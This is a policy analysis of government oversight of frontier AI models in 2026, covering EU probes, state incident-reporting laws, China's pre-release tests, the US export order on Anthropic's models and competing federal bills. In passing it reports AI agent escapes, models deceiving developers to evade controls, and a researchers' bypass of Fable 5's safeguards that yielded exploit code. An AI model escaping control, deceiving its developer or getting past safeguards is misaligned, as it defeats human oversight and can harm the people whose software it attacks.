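The AI Office follows capabilities as well as compliance. At a meeting of the AI Act Advisory Forum on 16 November, it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This doesn't establish whether officials have measured any unreleased model themselves.

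On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had announced no finding that either company broke the law.

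### Mythos reaches the EU's cybersecurity agency

On 10 September, the European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had offered access in late May, but negotiations over its type and extent lasted months, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). American restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks.

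Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, nine days before the confirmation, but ENISA did not get it. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency already had GPT-6 Astra. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* says it got Astra about a week after the launch. The agency began testing Mythos 5 and Astra after other organisations were already using them.

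The known facts fit an ordinary negotiation over access to Mythos. Clubic describes the access as one of the first uses of Article 55, which is doubtful because that article sets duties for providers, and the Commission's power to evaluate models comes from a different part of the act. Anthropic also made its offer more than two months before the Commission could enforce any of these rules. The approaching deadline and a May letter from 30 members of the European Parliament may still have strengthened the EU's bargaining position.

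### What developers tell US states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

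Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. This is the most direct duty in the state laws to inform officials about models that nobody outside the company can use. But the summary is about risk, so a company could truthfully report that the risk is low without giving any test scores. The summaries can also go out of date quickly. If time horizons double every four months, the best model's horizon could grow by about 70% between quarterly summaries.

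Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. The law lets the state's Attorney General seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the right to test models itself.

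Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside checks on AI. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers would have received some legal protection in return for certification. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. The register would help officials judge who is responsible for an audit, but it would not add information about a model's abilities.

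From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California usually allows 15 days. The New York reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will also assess large developers and issue annual reports. Doing this every year could build its expertise on frontier models, if the state funds it well enough to hire people who understand them.

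Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Auditors can check what a company has reported, while incident reports usually give the company's own account.

### What China tests before release

China has required a form of pre-release assessment since August 2023. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal deployment.

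TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what providers should test. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Each provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

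The document also tells providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help to create malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for those abilities. Meeting all the numerical requirements therefore does not show how good a model is at hacking.

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published research that tested models for cyberattack skills, biological and chemical knowledge, self-replication and deception, but China's published rules did not require such tests before release. Z.ai likewise described its delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights as time for its own safety work. Chinese officials may test frontier models in secret, as the NSA can in the United States, but the published rules are not evidence that they do.

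In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. If an agent built in one country attacked systems in the other, the channel could help officials find out quickly whether the attack was an accident. Officials would learn little about the capability ceiling from the channel unless the two governments also exchanged test results, which both have military and commercial reasons to keep secret.

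### How the jurisdictions compare

| Jurisdiction | Legal power | Access before release | Coverage of internal deployment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None to demand models | Usually, by agreement; disrupted in September 2026 | Only if a developer shares the model | Selected evaluations and one trends report |
| European Union | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | The AI Office gets a report around launch; ENISA got Mythos 5 and Astra after release | Disputed | Company summaries at most; replies to the Commission are not public |
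| California | Reporting duties, with penalties | No | Yes, through regular summaries of risk | Company frameworks and release reports; an anonymised incident summary from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Reporting duties, with penalties | No | Partly, though "extensively" is undefined | Company frameworks and the new office's annual reports |
| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | – | – | – |
| China | Security assessment and filing for services open to the public | Yes, but the required tests mainly concern content | No | Lists of registered services, without test results |

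## What changed once governments acted on what models can do?

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but it had not done so by early December 2026. No American statute on AI gives the US government that power, yet a government order in June led Anthropic to take two of the world's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models. Anthropic launched both models on 9 June, and on 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use them.

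### A letter to one company

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for exports it could previously make freely. American export controls are usually public rules that bind every exporter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment over sales to China, often before issuing a broader public restriction.

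Bloomberg saw a copy of Anthropic's letter, and Business Standard carried its report. Until further notice, Anthropic had to get an individual licence to export either model to any destination or give any foreign person access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in its own US offices use either model.

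Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

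The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply with the order on foreign nationals only by switching off both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, including the cyber defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

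### The reported reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary, and his department declined to comment at the time. Anthropic and the press provided the explanation. Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Gold reports that the government said the method gave Fable 5 abilities on the level of Mythos.

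Anthropic disagreed from the first evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as few, minor and already known, and said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can rule out such bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

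Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in tests. All eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them on models already on the market.

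Anthropic compared only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. A determined attacker might have obtained more by using the same method on harder targets. An official who heard of the bypass on 12 June could not have known how much an attacker could do with it. Anthropic could reply that its staff had been ready to find out, and that asking them to would have been much less disruptive than a shutdown.

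The bypass also explains only part of the order. Mythos 5 already lacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, so a way around those safeguards made no difference to it. An export control also wouldn't stop American criminals, who could have used the bypass as easily as foreign ones. Concern about foreign intelligence services fits the order better. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. On 30 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

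A reported failure of safeguards therefore prompted the order, rather than a new measurement of ability. Officials had known about Mythos-level hacking since the spring, and Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The tip that led to action came from a private company three days after the launch.

### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). For a few days, these organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public had no access to Fable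 5, the version with more safeguards.

Four days later Commerce withdrew the controls entirely, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department's export-control bureau had also revised its assessment of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

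Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI also considered the old safeguards that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less to the outcome than the commitments did.

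The June dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have begun drafting one. Their proposal would score a bypass by how much it helps a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models offered the same help. A scale like this could give officials a published basis for acting, though so far the companies writing it are those whose products would be scored.

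On the day he lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He relied on export-control law, so the word "approve" does not necessarily contradict the separate executive order, whose disclaimer of compulsory licensing or preclearance covers only its section on frontier models. Developers learned that the voluntary framework did not replace the government's older powers.

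Some European lawmakers described the US government's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

### Twenty partners for GPT-5.6

The White House's offices for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to, Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. Altman spoke to Lutnick about the model on 24 June, and two days later OpenAI launched it to about 20 partners.

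According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the lasting default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wider launch, which followed in July.

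OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and, according to Fortune (2026), contrasted it with Anthropic's case. The Decoder saw the customer-by-customer approval as reason to doubt that the government's review was really voluntary. No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but Anthropic's two newest products were still offline when the White House asked, so OpenAI had reason to think hard before refusing. Fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation, since a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the order to Anthropic.

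Officials may have wanted to hold GPT-5.6 Sol back mainly because they had no settled way to review it. The limit does not seem to have depended on a fixed level of ability. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical" for cybersecurity, but ten weeks later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical, and it attributed the restrictions on Astra to its own policies. Between the two launches, the government finished its voluntary framework and OpenAI submitted Astra for review.

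### Who draws up the list?

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), republished by ChinaTechNews.com, cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which companies and agencies could get the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. One source said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts of this kind, and that the White House would control the choice through "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had launched that week.

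A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that testing and meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That denial does not fit GPT-5.6 well, because Altman had told his staff that the government was approving customers one by one, and the list of early partners is part of a release's scope. A government could still vet those partners and leave the general launch to the company, and the June executive order does provide for officials to help choose partners.

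Later events suggest that the companies continued to run at least much of their programmes themselves. In October Anthropic made Glasswing part of a larger scheme that security teams can apply to join, and in November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak's Red tier. Neither development shows whether officials see the names before the companies grant access.

Control over the list matters to defenders as well as the companies. Defenders left off it have to protect their systems without a tool that others already have, and nobody has published criteria for claiming a place. Competitors also pay attention. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, reacted to the Chinese model Kimi K3 by warning that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

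### The dispute over the June order

Commerce had issued is-informed letters before, as Just Security points out, but none as broad as this one, which covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown identifies several other departures from past practice.

The department treated a model as a controlled item, although an earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only model weights. The department also treated remote use as an export. A customer who sends prompts to Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights or source code, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014, in opinions still on its website, that this kind of access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The regulation on military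 intelligence names particular countries, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Britons.

However, Mayer Brown finds that the public record provides a factual basis for concluding that foreign military intelligence might misuse such capable models. One could accept this and still doubt that it justified a worldwide ban.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce then withdrew the controls, which left little for a judge to strike down. A court may therefore never decide that question, and the department could rely on the same reading of the law again.

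The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the larger problem is the lack of rules for the government. It wrote in October that officials can take a model off the market without publishing their reasons, meeting a stated threshold or offering an appeal. A president could use that freedom, it said, to punish a company for what its models express, which the First Amendment protects. It cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, who said the administration would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato suggests that this amounts to "jawboning", in which officials use threats to get agreements that are voluntary only in name.

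The Legion suit shows that at least a customer can try going to court, so Cato overstates the case when it says companies cannot. But Cato is right to complain about discretion, because Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had restricted them, and the same department will judge whether Anthropic has kept its promises. Such discretion invites suspicion, and Just Security notes speculation that the administration singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. No public evidence establishes that motive, and two weeks later the White House also restricted OpenAI, though less strictly.

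Defenders of the order can point out that officials had no better tool. The voluntary framework was ten days old and had no finished procedures, Congress had passed no AI law, and waiting for one could have left a dangerous model online for months. If officials thought the bypass might give anyone Mythos-level hacking, a temporary shutdown could seem minor compared with the possible damage. Mayer Brown describes Commerce as having used the tools at its disposal, and Commerce could still design better ones later. Even Just Security concedes that, without wider safety rules, the department may be able to issue only private directives to one company at a time.

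That argument supports acting quickly more than it supports secrecy. Commerce could have sent the same letter and, within days, published an account of the kind of threat it saw and what Anthropic had to do about it. Mayer Brown mentions that, in the longer term, the department could also publish a new export category that lists the technical features it worries about, so that every developer would know when it was close to being covered.

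### Bills that would set rules

Anthropic has responded by drafting its own bill and showing it to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of the draft. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

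Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It uses similar figures for damage and casualties but gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, with a fresh finding for each renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

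| | The June order | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce Secretary, with later review by a court |
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | "Imminent catastrophic risk", with similar figures |
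| Internal use | Only by foreign employees | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | None | – | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Stated reasons | None in detail | – | Required, with conditions for lifting the order |
| State laws | Unaffected | Overrides some | Bars new state duties in the same areas |

The two bills would have handled the June case differently. Under Anthropic's bill, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a bypass that had exposed a few minor flaws created an imminent risk of a billion-dollar loss. It would probably have failed, unless it had evidence it has never published. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have acted first and defended himself afterwards. The episode took 18 days from the first letter to the withdrawal, so one provisional order could have covered all of it.

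The difference may be larger than it appears from the shared figures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, and an imminent one as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A Secretary could argue that a very capable model presents that kind of risk every day, even when no disaster is approaching. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

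Neither bill would necessarily prevent a repeat of what happened in June. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick cited the risk of technology leaking to foreign intelligence, and a later Secretary could do the same. Anthropic's bill would forbid agencies other than Commerce to suspend models, but Commerce is the agency that administers export controls.

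The FRONTIER Act's routine duties could be more useful than its emergency powers for tracking what models can do. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use as well as from products. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a capable model that needs less training compute could fall outside the law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

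Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would require companies to build a way to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so when the government considers a model too dangerous.

### What the new Congress can pass

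*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December. The election changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes.

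Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. It would also let stricter state laws remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as a move to "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum, and notes that Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. The change would protect California's quarterly summaries of internal risk if they go beyond the federal duties. It would also remove the single national standard that the industry badly wants.

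President Trump opposes binding rules, and his veto is the main obstacle. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that getting the 67 Senate and 290 House votes needed to override a veto would be much harder. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The FRONTIER Act would start further from those numbers without its Republican co-author. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

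Congress can make a veto less likely by attaching measures to budget or defence bills that a president is reluctant to reject, and Wiblin suggests using such a bill to fund CAISSI properly. Committees can also hold hearings and question company staff under oath, which requires no new law. Wiblin's proposed questions include which models OpenAI and Anthropic are training now, how much computing they use, and whether they have left any embarrassing safety tests unpublished. The public would learn more about the capability ceiling from truthful answers than from anything the voluntary framework has produced.

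### How developers may respond

A company that knows officials may act on its disclosures has reasons to change what it discloses and when. The clearest evidence is for earlier sharing. When Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic promised to expand designated government partners' early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work beside government testers, give the testers computing power, and share its reports on malicious use with them before publication.

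Some of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing in 2024, and OpenAI was already showing officials GPT-5.6 when the June order came. The order seems to have expanded an existing practice, particularly for the US government, which in September asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American testers had finished.

Companies may also restrict a model before anyone tells them to. The new classifier on Fable 5 is a small example. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it accepted this to satisfy the government about a technique that Anthropic considered low-risk. With the extra blocking, the public model shows slightly less of what the underlying model can do. Larger restrictions are harder to attribute to government pressure. Anthropic withheld Mythos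 Preview in April, two months before the executive order, and OpenAI said its limits on Astra came from its own safety framework.

A company could also avoid attention by using a model internally for longer. The voluntary framework gives companies a reason to do this, because its review period depends on a planned release to partners. The export order, by contrast, applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees and so disrupted work inside the company. Such an order can therefore apply to a model that a developer keeps in-house, provided that officials know the model exists.

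So far there is little sign that companies have responded by using models internally for longer before releasing them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before giving partners access in April. Astra went on sale in September, about five weeks after the first public evidence that OpenAI's staff were using it, though they may have started earlier. Two models are too few to show a trend, and comparing released models leaves out any that a company decided to keep internal. Anthropic had three unreleased models by the autumn, but no public evidence connects them with fear of regulation. Competition and a shortage of chips, which AI researchers had named as reasons for secrecy the year before, could explain them equally well.

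Of the possible changes, a decline in reporting would harm outsiders most and be the hardest to detect. In June Amazon's researchers reported a bypass, and customers lost two models for weeks. The next partner to find a bypass may be more cautious about whom it tells. Developers may also hesitate to publish alarming test results if officials could treat them as grounds for a shutdown. OpenAI initially published less than usual about GPT-5.6, though it released a system card with the preview and promised an expanded set of results for the general launch. A limited launch is an ordinary reason to hold some results back.

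The most public disclosure since June goes against the prediction. Less than two months after Anthropic's models came back online, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical for cyber. A company intent on avoiding official attention could have defended a lower rating. Anthropic published an account of the bypass that had cost it three weeks of sales and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit more bypasses. It also promised to tell the government promptly about significant bypasses, but made no such promise to the public.
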